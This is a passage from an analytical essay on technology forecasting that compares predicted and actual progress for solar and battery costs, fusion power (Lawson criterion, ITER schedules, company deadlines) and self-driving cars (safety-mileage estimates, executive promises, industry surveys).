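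Other comparisons from the same sector show larger errors. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that the models economists use to plan the energy transition assumed solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020. They fell by about 15% a year, which over ten years is a drop of about 80% rather than 23%. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in a decade, even though solar had achieved one.

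Battery prices fell decades sooner than experts forecast. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks. Together, the forecasts put the price of battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but the market price reached that level in 2024.

Experts have been too optimistic about the cost of nuclear fission. *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021) found that forecasters had overestimated cost reductions for nuclear power and underestimated them for offshore wind. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. One explanation is that technologies made in small, standard units become cheaper faster than large or complex ones, as research cited by Gambhir's team found. An expert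 who expects ordinary progress from every technology will therefore be wrong about both kinds.

That pattern can help to forecast technologies without a cost record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much they have to be customised for each project, then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for similar technologies. When they checked the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, its cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. Experts may therefore know something useful about a technology's future cost even if they can't state the cost itself, although all three test cases had already reached the market.

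### From a cost to a date

A learning curve predicts what a technology will cost in a given year. It gives an arrival date only if the forecaster also knows how cheap the technology has to be. If the cost is now C, the target is C* and log cost falls by s a year, the wait is

ln(C/C*) / s years.

Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and never got cheaper. With a slope of s = 0.10, solar catches up after ln(3)/0.10 = 11 years, in 2024. But the slope has a standard error of K/√m = 0.15/√33, or about 0.026, so the true value could easily be 0.126 or 0.074. The table shows how the wait changes with the slope.

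| Cost must fall to | Wait if s = 0.10 | Wait if s = 0.126 | Wait if s = 0.074 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 11 years | 9 years | 15 years |
| One tenth | 23 years | 18 years | 31 years |
| One hundredth | 46 years | 37 years | 62 years |

The same error in the slope throws the forecast off by more years when the target is further away, and the technology can be late by more years than it can be early. Lafond's team later used a longer record for solar panels and got a slope of 0.12, which would shorten the 11-year wait to nine years.

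The yearly noise widens the range further. Under Farmer and Lafond's full formula, there is a 10% chance that panels will cost less than a third of their 2013 price after five years, and an 11% chance that they will still cost more than a third of it after thirty. The 80% range for the date is therefore about 25 years wide, even though panels are one of the best-documented technologies in the world and the target is exact. The range is wider for noisy technologies that improve slowly. In Lafond's data, the log cost of primary aluminium fell by 0.022 a year with noise of 0.08. At that rate, its cost would take about 50 years to fall to a third, but changing the slope by one standard error in either direction gives about 30 years or more than 120.

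An error in the target also changes the date, as it does for codebreaking quantum computers. If the competitor costs half what the forecaster assumed, solar takes another seven years to match it.

A forecaster who uses Wright's law must also predict production. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* finds that battery prices fall by 28% each time cumulative production doubles, and forecasts $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Falling from $100 to $27 takes four doublings, or about six years at the 60% yearly production growth that the paper reports, so the 2050 date makes sense only if growth slows sharply.

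The slope of a learning curve can change. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that each doubling of onshore wind capacity had recently cut its cost by 35–46%, two to four times the long-term rate. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that space launch costs have followed Wright's law closely, but began to fall faster with each doubling around 2010. A forecaster who used the earlier slope would have expected a slower fall. The paper forecasts that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will drop from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040, if payloads keep growing at the average rate since 2010.

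Researchers can also disagree about what counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) studied electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water. A modeller has to decide whether building plants in one region lowers costs in another, and whether experience with one design lowers the cost of others. Different reasonable answers lead to very different cost forecasts, even with the same learning rate.

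### Only the survivors have cost records

These hindcasts cover technologies that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement, including crude oil, gas-fired power plants and nuclear electricity. They chose these using each technology's whole record, including the years the hindcasts were supposed to predict, so a forecaster in 1970 wouldn't have known which to leave out.

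Nuclear power is a clear counterexample to the idea that new technologies get cheaper, but it is weaker evidence against extrapolating trends. Someone who fitted Farmer and Lafond's model to rising nuclear costs would have predicted further rises, and might well have done better than the experts who kept expecting cheap reactors. But in the 1950s there was no cost record to fit, and by the time there was one, utilities had already built many of the plants.

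A more serious problem is how technologies get into the data. The researchers collected costs from published sources and chose technologies mainly because data were available. Lafond's team warns that its dataset, which comes from published learning curves, is likely to have "a strong sample bias". A technology must have been on sale for years to have a long record of unit costs. This excludes fusion power, which has never been sold, and any technology that inventors gave up on before finding a customer. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated their analysis with random halves of their dataset, so no small group of technologies is responsible for the findings, but every half still contained only technologies that had reached the market.

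Judging by these backtests, once a technology is on sale and getting cheaper, its costs will probably keep falling at a broadly similar rate for a decade or two. The data can't show whether a laboratory technology will ever reach that stage.

### Sudden breaks

A trend can also break after a long smooth run. The errors Farmer and Lafond measured include those from several changes of trend, but their longest forecasts extended only 20 years ahead. AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps covers much longer periods. Grace reports that 32% of the trends had at least one clear jump worth more than a century of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* lists jumps in 20 of 38 trends, counting those worth ten years or more of progress and less clear-cut cases.

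On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear jump, which would be only 2% over a 20-year forecast. The team focused on likely jumps, which pushes this estimate up. But some of the records go back thousands of years and most of the jumps came after 1800, which pushes it down for modern technology.

Jumps often came with a lasting change in the growth rate. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Forecasters should therefore be wary of extrapolating from the old growth rate after a jump.

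Costs can also change smoothly while performance jumps. For about a thousand years, explosives had been between half and twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. Yet a cost curve for explosives might have shown nothing unusual in 1945. Grace's team found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, although their cost estimates were very uncertain.

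Some of the jumps came from thresholds. In 1903, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but it could travel only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes then improved in both speed and range, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when an aeroplane first flew the necessary 1,600 miles or so without stopping. It crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

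Long-range missiles caused another jump in 1957. A missile that coasts most of the way has to be launched extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so was certain to beat the aeroplanes' record by a huge margin. Grace argues that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this jump. As in the solar example, they would have needed a fairly steady trend and a known target, which they could have calculated from the width of the Atlantic.

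## Fusion: published estimates and programme plans

Fusion researchers can also calculate their target in advance. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. At the temperature it needs, about 100 million degrees, the fuel is a *plasma*, a gas whose atoms have broken up into nuclei and electrons. A plasma that hot loses heat quickly, and a reactor is useful only if fusion replaces enough of the lost heat. According to the *Lawson criterion* of 1955, whether it does depends on the plasma's density (n), temperature (T) and *confinement time* (τ), which is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which heat escapes.

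A cubic metre of plasma with density n and temperature T holds heat in proportion to nT, and loses it at a rate proportional to nT/τ, where τ is the energy confinement time. Nuclei have to meet in pairs to fuse, so fusion heating grows with n². Between about 100 and 200 million degrees, it also grows roughly with T². The ratio of fusion heating to heat loss therefore grows roughly with n × T × τ. When this product reaches a fixed value, fusion replaces all the lost heat and the plasma *ignites*, which means it needs no outside heating. For deuterium and tritium that value is about 3 × 10²¹, with n in particles per cubic metre, T in thousands of electronvolts (each about 12 million degrees) and τ in seconds.

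The same balance gives the fusion gain, Q. Only a fifth of the energy from each reaction stays in the plasma, because neutrons carry off the rest. If a steadily heated plasma has reached a fraction x of the ignition value, then

Q = 5x / (1 − x).

| Share of the ignition value | Fusion gain (Q) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.56 |
| 17% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 67% | 10 |
| 90% | 45 |

Raising the product nTτ from 50% to 90% of its ignition value less than doubles it but multiplies the gain by nine. The product is therefore a better measure of steady progress than the gain, which stays close to zero for most of the way to ignition.

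A gain (Q) above 1 isn't enough for a plant to sell electricity. Suppose a plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity, and its heating system wastes half the electricity it draws. For each unit of heat put into the plasma, the plant uses two units of electricity and generates 0.4 × (Q + 1). It breaks even at Q = 4. To sell four-fifths of the electricity it generates, it needs Q = 24.

A fusion plant that produces net electricity may still not produce it at an affordable price. Suppose a one-gigawatt plant costs $10 billion and its owners need 8% of that each year to cover their financing. If the plant runs 80% of the time, they have to charge about $114 per megawatt-hour. If repairs cut that to 40% of the time, they have to charge about $228.

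### The first forecasts

In August 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy by predicting that researchers would learn to release controlled fusion energy within two decades. No one had yet confined a plasma at close to the necessary temperature.

Less than three years later, in January 1958, Britain's Harwell laboratory announced that ZETA, its ring-shaped fusion machine, was producing neutrons. John Cockcroft, the laboratory's director, told reporters he was 90% certain that they came from fusion in a hot plasma. The laboratory withdrew the claim in May. Instabilities had accelerated a small number of nuclei, which fused when they hit others, while the plasma as a whole was too cool. A bigger machine would not have turned this effect into a power source. The scientists had misjudged what they had already achieved, rather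 than the speed of future progress.

In February 1968, David Rose, a fusion researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might take another 20 to 30 years to reach the power grid. That implied fusion electricity on the grid between about 1993 and 2003. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* compares this forecast with optimistic estimates from half a century later, which put the first plants on the grid no sooner than 2040.

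Rose made the forecast when the physics looked discouraging. Post (1971), in *Fusion*, explained why the early machines had failed. In the simplest ones, the whole plasma slid sideways across the magnetic field and hit the wall within microseconds. Researchers fixed this by reshaping the field, but turbulence still let the plasma leak out in milliseconds. A steady reactor needed to hold it for between a tenth of a second and about a second. For years the leak seemed to follow a rule proposed by the physicist David Bohm, under which confinement gets worse as the plasma gets hotter. Around 1966, losses in the world's largest ring-shaped machine, at Princeton, still matched this rule.

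Later in 1968, Soviet scientists presented the measurements that persuaded much of the field. They came from T-3, a *tokamak* (a ring-shaped machine that drives a strong current through the plasma to help hold it in place). T-3 held a plasma at about 10 million degrees for about 10 milliseconds, far longer than Bohm's rule allowed. By Post's figures, the plasma was still ten times too cool, and its confinement time was 10 to 100 times too short. Post, a fusion researcher and self-described optimist, admitted that optimism had led the field into "premature rejoicing" before.

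### Published estimates from 1985 to 2022

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that mentioned how far off fusion was. They fitted one curve to estimates for a first plant supplying the grid and another to estimates for a first commercial plant. The grid-plant curve gives 19.3 years away in 1992, 28.3 in 2002, 27.8 in 2012 and 17.8 in 2022, which implies arrival in about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The commercial-plant curve peaks at 53 years away in 2001. Takeda and colleagues concluded that the joke about fusion always being 30 years away is wrong, and that progress towards fusion is accelerating.

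Their data give much weaker support than this suggests. They also fitted straight lines, which fall by 2.5 years per decade for the first plant and 4.3 for the commercial plant. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two slopes, but the regression table and the next sentence give them correctly.) Neither trend is statistically significant. If there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least as steep about 21% of the time for the first plant and 17% for the commercial one. The curves fit better, with corresponding figures of 1.7% and 0.4%, so there is some evidence that the estimates rose and then fell.

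For the first plant, however, the rise depends on one publication. Only one of the 23 estimates in that group dates from before 2000: a 1989 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, quoted as "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away". The past tense suggests that the report may have been describing an older belief. The claim that scientists in 1992 thought fusion was 19.3 years away is therefore weak, because it rests almost entirely on this sentence. Without it, a straight line through the other 22 estimates falls by 5.7 years per decade, and chance would produce a slope this steep only about 2% of the time. The evidence that estimates have become shorter since 2000 is therefore stronger than Takeda's straight line implies.

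At least 12 of the 46 rows in the table of quotations aren't forecasts but versions of the old joke that fusion is always some number of years away. Eleven of these are among the 26 figures in the commercial group. One is a 2011 book described as trying "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away", which is recorded as an estimate of 50 years. Takeda and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that authors pick which number to repeat, so the number reflects their own expectations. They may be partly right, because the number in the joke was usually 50 between 1996 and 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018, but a curve fitted to those entries still partly measures how people tell the joke.

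Other entries are about different milestones. One of the first-plant estimates from 2006 is for finishing a plant's design, and one from 2020 is for the first burning plasma, an experiment that would supply no electricity. A 2022 statement that fusion would not power any grid until the 2030s "at the earliest" counts as an eight-year estimate, although it gives only a lower limit. The 2005 and 2012 editions of one textbook, counted as two separate estimates, both say that a plant could be supplying the grid within 30 years. These are the closest estimates in the collection to the joke.

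A few of the dates have passed. A 2005 history of the American programme gave 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant, and a 2016 article said commercial fusion electricity was probably ten years away. Both were wrong. A 2000 statement that fusion was "at least" 25 years away and a 2006 statement that it was "at least" 20 years away have held up, but a lower limit is much easier to get right than a date.

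Takeda, who also co-founded a fusion company, told Gizmodo in May 2026 that scientists "now" believe fusion is 17.8 years away. That figure was the fitted value for 2022. If the expected date had stayed the same, fusion would have been about 14 years away by May 2026.

### Forecasts that depended on money

The best evidence for Paz-Soldan's argument that fusion is late for lack of funding is *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*, a plan that the US Energy Research and Development Administration published in 1976. The plan gave a date for each of several levels of funding.

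| Funding path | Demonstration plant running by |
|---|---|
| Maximum effective effort | 1990 |
| Accelerated | 1993 |
| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Moderately expanding | 2005 |
| Level of effort | Possibly never |

Actual spending on magnetic fusion peaked in the mid-1980s at just under half a billion dollars a year. By the late 1990s it had fallen to about half that before adjusting for inflation, and in real terms it had dropped below even the lowest path in the plan. Congress passed a law in 1980 calling for a demonstration plant by the end of the century, but did not provide the money to build one.

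So it is unfair to count 1990, 1998 or 2005 as failed forecasts. The United States came close to testing only the lowest path. According to the plan, a plant might never be built on that path, and no plant exists. Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion start-up, told Gizmodo that uneven funding also did lasting damage, because researchers left the field during lean years and many never came back.

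This defence works only for forecasts made with stated conditions. Bhabha, for example, attached no budget to his prediction. Even when a forecast does depend on funding, a reader who wants to know when fusion will arrive also needs to know how likely the funding is. If planners think fusion is achievable by 1998 only with a large budget, and they have a one-in-five chance of getting it, they can't put the probability of fusion by 1998 higher than one in five. Low funding can also be an effect of slow progress as well as a cause, because a programme that keeps missing its targets finds it harder to get money.

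The physics was uncertain too, so more money would not have guaranteed the promised results. The United States built the large tokamak it was planning in 1976, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, which was meant to reach roughly Q = 1. Its best result, in 1994, was about 0.27. One reason was that tokamaks lose heat faster when they are heated more strongly, a problem whose size became clear only in the early 1980s. In 1982 German researchers found a partial remedy, a way of running a tokamak that roughly doubled the confinement time. Planners in 1976 could not have foreseen either development.

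The National Ignition Facility is a clearer test because it received its funding. The United States finished building the laser in 2009 for about $3.5 billion and ran a campaign to achieve ignition by the end of September 2012. The facility did not achieve ignition until December 2022, ten years late. The main obstacle was that the fuel capsules collapsed less evenly than computer models had predicted.

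Post's 1971 survey shows that engineering problems can be underestimated as well. Post wrote that, with some important exceptions, a reactor posed no major engineering problems that the fusion, space or fission programmes hadn't already faced. The two exceptions named were heating the plasma and radiation damage to the reactor wall. Researchers have since made great progress on heating, but finding materials that can survive the radiation and heat is still among the main obstacles. The physicist Arianna Gleason answered "materials science" when Gizmodo asked her for the greatest obstacle to fusion power.

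### Progress towards ignition

Wurzel and Hsu compiled the Lawson product for decades of experiments, and the results are much more encouraging than the arrival dates. By the late 1990s, the Japanese tokamak JT-60U had reached a product of about 1.5 × 10²¹, half the ignition value. It used deuterium alone and ran at a temperature well above the most efficient one, so the simple formula for the gain, Q, doesn't apply. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England, using deuterium and tritium, reached a gain of 0.67.

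Extrapolating from these results would have been badly misleading. By Post's figures, T-3 fell short of a reactor by a factor of at least 100, and perhaps 1,000, in temperature and confinement time combined. If tokamaks closed all but a factor of two of that gap in about 28 years, the product doubled every three to five years. At that rate, one more doubling would have brought ignition soon after 2000, but no magnetic machine has clearly exceeded JT-60U's product since.

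The trend stopped because researchers had got nearly all they could from the existing machines. Post had pointed out that the time a plasma takes to leak out of a machine grows with the square of the machine's size, so designers can make up for imperfect confinement by building bigger. But each step costs more and takes longer than the last. After 1997 the next data point depended on governments agreeing to build a machine far larger than any before it, and a curve through past experiments could not be used to predict how long that would take. The pause may help explain why the published estimates were at their gloomiest in the early 2000s.

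Laser fusion advanced again in the 2020s. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility put 2.05 megajoules of laser energy into its target and got 3.15 megajoules out, a gain of about 1.5. The gain had nearly tripled by April 2025, when a shot yielded 8.6 megajoules. Tammy Ma, who directs fusion technology at the laboratory that runs the facility, told Gizmodo in 2026 that the facility had achieved ignition ten times. But the laser draws roughly 300 megajoules of electricity per shot, so even the 8.6-megajoule yield was only about 3% of the electricity used. The laser's designers built it for nuclear weapons research and did not need to make it efficient.

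### ITER's moving schedule

Progress in magnetic fusion has depended on ITER, a tokamak that Europe, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building together in southern France. Its goal is a gain of 10, and it will not generate electricity. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016. A 2010 schedule moved that date to 2019 and set the first use of deuterium and tritium for 2027. ITER (2024) published a side-by-side summary of the next two schedules when it announced the latest one.

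| Stage | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | about 2035 | 2035 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 |

The Physics World headline *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* refers to the first row, but the two dates in that row describe different events. The first plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief, low-energy test with little scientific value, after which engineers would have spent years adding parts. The operation planned for 2034 will use a more complete machine and begin 27 months of research. Fusion with deuterium and tritium, the most important stage, was delayed by four years.

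That date moved eight years between 2010 and 2016, a slip rate of 1.3, and another four years between 2016 and 2024, a slip rate of 0.5.

Most of ITER's latest delay had causes other than a lack of money. *IBF2025 ITER BASELINE* (2025), a presentation on the new schedule, lists late deliveries, quality problems, issues with the regulator, the Covid pandemic and "unrealistic plans". Physics World reports that the French nuclear regulator briefly stopped assembly in early 2022 over concerns about radiation shielding, and that the delay will cost an extra €5 billion.

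Since then the project has run ahead of schedule. The tokamak's ring has nine modules, and World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that the sixth was in place almost six months early. On 25 and 26 November, a crew of more than 100 people lowered the seventh between two already in place, with less than 5 centimetres to spare on each side. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives spring 2027, or the second quarter at the latest, for the remaining two. Engineers then have to weld the pieces into a single sealed chamber.

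ITER is six months ahead on one stage of assembly, but its research dates have not yet changed. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026) reported in July that ITER still expected to begin full research operation in the mid-2030s. Two years is also a short time to judge a schedule that runs to 2039. ITER's planners may have learned from earlier delays, or they may just have allowed more time for the early stages.

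### Company deadlines

Private companies have promised fusion much sooner. In a 2022 industry survey cited by Takeda and colleagues, three out of four companies expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s. Most of their important dates are therefore still ahead, but some have already passed.

| Company and milestone | Earlier date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems: full-scale test of its new magnets | 2021 | Met in 2021 |
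| Commonwealth Fusion Systems: Q > 1 in its SPARC tokamak | 2025 | Missed; SPARC was still unfinished in August 2026 |
| General Fusion: demonstration plant in England | 2025 | Missed |
| Helion: net electricity from its Polaris prototype | 2024 | Missed; Helion then changed the goal |
| Helion: electricity from its first commercial plant | 2028 | "Initial operations" in 2028, full power by the end of 2030 |

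The only deadline that a company met was for a component, the superconducting magnets made by Commonwealth Fusion Systems. The company is using strong magnets to get the performance of a large tokamak from one much smaller than ITER. According to Shankland, who works for the company, plasma physicists who reviewed the early plans for SPARC doubted only that anyone could make the magnets. The company proved the magnet design in 2021 and had tested 13 of the main production magnets by August 2026. Building the whole machine has taken longer than planned.

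At that point the company expected to start SPARC "in coming months". SPARC will first make a low-power plasma, then work up gradually to Q > 1. It is designed to exceed Q = 10, so it could fall well short of that and still pass 1. By the formula above, a gain of 1 needs a quarter of the Lawson product that a gain of 10 does. The company says its power plants will follow in the early 2030s. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced that it had raised $4 billion by July 2026. With that much money, the company will find it harder to blame further delays on funding than the government programmes of the 1980s did.

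Helion plans to recover energy directly from the plasma as it expands against a magnetic field, rather than using heat to make steam and generate electricity. If that worked very efficiently, the company could produce net electricity at a much lower gain than the 4 in the earlier example. Neuhauser reports that Helion's contract with Microsoft requires the plant to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether that includes supplying any electricity. Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026) gives the end of 2030 as the new date for reaching the full 50 megawatts.

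Some physicists doubt that Helion's approach can work. Neuhauser describes two papers from 2026. In one, Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. In the other, Karl Lackner found that the nuclei in a power plant probably wouldn't stay much hotter than the electrons, which Helion's design requires them to do. Helion replies that it can recover energy far more efficiently than older estimates assume, and before the nuclei cool. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because Helion publishes less about its research than its competitors do. If Nicolas and Lackner are right, the problem is more serious than a two-year delay, because no date can be given for a working plant.

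Governments have set later dates for their own plants, and none of those dates has arrived. Britain aims to finish STEP, a plant that would supply electricity, by 2040. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended having a pilot plant running by 2040 at the latest. China is building BEST, a smaller tokamak similar enough to ITER that ITER's staff will help start it up and use it to test their own procedures. A 2012 European roadmap set a goal of fusion electricity by 2050, but by 2019 the head of the European programme expected the demonstration plant to start operating in the 2050s. The roadmap bases that plant's design on results from ITER, so further delays there would probably push the plant back again.

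## Self-driving cars: company deadlines, industry surveys and one dated public record

No fusion plant has sold electricity yet, but driverless taxis carry hundreds of thousands of paying passengers a week. We can therefore compare forecasts of self-driving cars with what happened, although people disagree about whether these taxis are what the forecasters meant.

A car that drives itself most of the time still needs a driver, so a taxi company saves no wages until the car can safely travel with nobody at the wheel. Engineers describe progress towards this in levels. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes but a person has to watch the road. At Level 3, the person can look away in some conditions but must take over when asked. A Level 4 car needs no driver within set limits, such as one city in good weather, and a Level 5 car needs no driver anywhere. Companies can therefore cross the threshold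 in a few easy places long before they cross it everywhere.

### Why a good demonstration proves so little

Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and its engineers halve that rate every year. Suppose also that the public will accept the car without a driver once it makes only one such mistake per 100 million miles. The rate has to fall by a factor of 10,000, which takes log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 years. The fleet in the table has 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year.

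| Year | Miles per dangerous mistake | Chance of a perfect 20-mile demonstration | Mistakes per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 99.8% | 5,000 |
| 5 | 320,000 | 99.99% | 156 |
| 10 | 10 million | 99.9998% | 5 |
| 13.3 | 100 million | 99.99998% | 0.5 |

The demonstration looks finished in year 0 because someone who took a 20-mile ride every day that year would have about an even chance of never seeing a mistake. But a company that removed the drivers that year would have about 14 dangerous mistakes a day.

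The date is also sensitive to the pace of improvement. If the rate halves every two years instead, the wait is 27 years. The rate may not keep halving steadily, because engineers learn from mistakes, and by year 10 the fleet makes only five a year.

### How many miles it takes to prove safety

A company also has to show that its cars are safe. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how much driving that would take. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is below F when

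n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F), or about 3/F.

For the human death rate, n is 275 million miles. Self-driving cars will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to measure their death rate to within 20%, and the miles needed for an 80% chance of showing that it is 20% lower than the human rate.

| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
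|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

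A contributor to a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would take 14 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. But a company can't test whether empty cars are safe by putting 100,000 of them on the road.

Regulators avoided this problem by letting companies start small without proof about deaths. Kalra and Paddock had recommended a similar approach, with pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in. Someone who read their 11 billion miles as the threshold for opening a service would have been far too pessimistic. Waymo, Google's sister company and the American leader in driverless taxis, opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020. By March 2026 its cars were covering more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026). At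 that pace, 11 billion miles would take about 50 years. A bigger improvement takes fewer miles to detect, and if the cars halved the death rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula would require a little over a billion.

### Company deadlines

Executives set much shorter timetables. The table lists twelve well-known promises made between 2012 and 2019, with the speaker's or company's own words in quotation marks.

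| Year | Company | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google | "You can count on one hand" the years until ordinary people experience this | 2017 | Public trial with safety drivers in 2017; driverless rides in 2020 |
| 2013 | Nissan | "Commercially-viable Autonomous Drive" in several models | 2020 | Missed |
| 2015 | Google | The project leader's son, then 11, would not need a driving licence | About 2019 | Missed |
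| 2015 | Tesla | "Complete autonomy in approximately two years" | 2017 | Missed |
| 2016 | Tesla | A drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | 2017 | Missed |
| 2016 | BMW | Fully automated cars in production | 2021 | Missed |
| 2016 | Ford | "Fully Autonomous Vehicle for Ride Sharing" | 2021 | Missed |
| 2016 | Lyft | Driverless cars to provide "the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | 2021 | Missed |
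| 2017 | Baidu | Fully autonomous driving on highways and open city roads | 2020 | Missed; driverless paid rides in parts of two cities from 2022 |
| 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis "at scale in dense urban environments" | 2019 | Missed; small paid service in San Francisco from 2022 |
| 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguar taxis, enough for a million trips a day | 2022 | Missed; about 1,500 cars in May 2025 |
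| 2019 | Tesla | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Missed |

These promises became famous partly because they failed, so the table can't show how often companies miss their deadlines. A chart kept by the roboticist Rodney Brooks has the same limitation. It shows 20 predictions that major executives had made by 2017, 18 of them due by the end of 2025. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reported that none of the 18 had come true, even late.

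Executives were wrong about when driverless rides would start, and more wrong about how quickly a company could go from the first rides to millions. Google, Baidu and General Motors each had a small driverless service running two or three years after the date they had given. Lyft, Waymo and Tesla had promised large numbers, and in late 2026 they were at least four years past their deadlines and still far short of those numbers.

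Many of these statements were also sales talk. Tesla was charging customers in advance for a "Full Self-Driving" option, and General Motors was addressing investors. In the same years, some engineers were more cautious. In 2016 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project and whose son appears in the table, told a conference that driverless cars might be three years away or thirty, and that the answer was "a bit of both" because some places were so much easier than others. In January 2017 Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said the industry was "not even close" to Level 5. In 2021, according to a memo by California's vehicle regulator, a Tesla engineer told officials that a public claim by Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, did not match "engineering reality".

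A speaker's purpose may be a better guide to a forecast's reliability than whether the speaker is an engineer or an executive. Urmson, an engineer, gave both the hopeful deadline and the cautious range. Pratt was lowering expectations and the Tesla engineer was answering a regulator, so neither had much to gain from an early date.

Musk gave short deadlines for years. In 2015 he promised full autonomy within two years, and in July 2021 he admitted that he had underestimated the difficulty (Hwang, 2022, *What's Next Step for Autonomous Vehicles?*). According to Brooks, Tesla's robotaxis still had a person on board or in a car following behind in August 2026, more than ten years after the two-year forecast. Bad luck is a poor explanation for such a long delay.

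Waymo's recent promises have been more modest and more accurate. It said it would add Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and it did. For 2026 it promised five more American cities, which would double its total to ten. These plans repeated what the company had already done elsewhere, so they required little guesswork about the technology.

### Surveys of the industry

The consultancy McKinsey has asked industry leaders every two years since 2021 when they expect self-driving cars to arrive. The first survey, *What's next for autonomous vehicles?*, covered 75 executives from car makers, transport companies and software firms working on autonomous driving, and the 2025 survey had 91 respondents.

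| Milestone | 2021 survey | 2023 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale | 2026 or later | 2030 | 2030 |
| Driverless trucks | 2026 or later | 2028–2031 | 2032 |
| Private cars, Level 4 on highways | 2024–2025 | not given | not given |
| Private cars, Level 4 in cities | not given | 2030 | 2032 |

McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* reported that the expected dates had slipped by two to three years on average between 2021 and 2023, a slip rate of 1 to 1.5 years per year, so most uses of the technology got no closer or moved further away. McKinsey's *Where to next?* found a further slip of one to two years by 2025, a rate of 0.5 to 1. Most uses got closer over that period, but by less than the two years that had passed.

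McKinsey has published slightly inconsistent dates for its earlier robotaxi forecast. The 2023 article said robotaxis would be available at large scale "by 2030", while the 2025 article said the earlier forecast had been 2029. Depending on which is right, the date slipped by a year or not at all. The 2025 article also describes the milestone as a global rollout, which is more demanding than large-scale availability.

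The respondents had reasons to be hopeful because they worked in the industry, and in 2021 those from start-ups gave earlier dates than those from established companies. Several companies left the market between the surveys, so the later samples may have missed some of the people with the worst experiences. Other differences between the samples could also explain some of the slip.

One of the 2021 forecasts was clearly wrong. Respondents expected the first private cars with Level 4 highway driving by 2024 or 2025, but by the third survey car makers had only begun to release Level 3 models. Many respondents had also lowered their expectations for private cars in general. The share who expected the mass market to move to Level 3 or higher fell from 52% in 2023 to 39% in 2025, when 49% thought the market would centre on advanced Level 2 systems until at least 2035.

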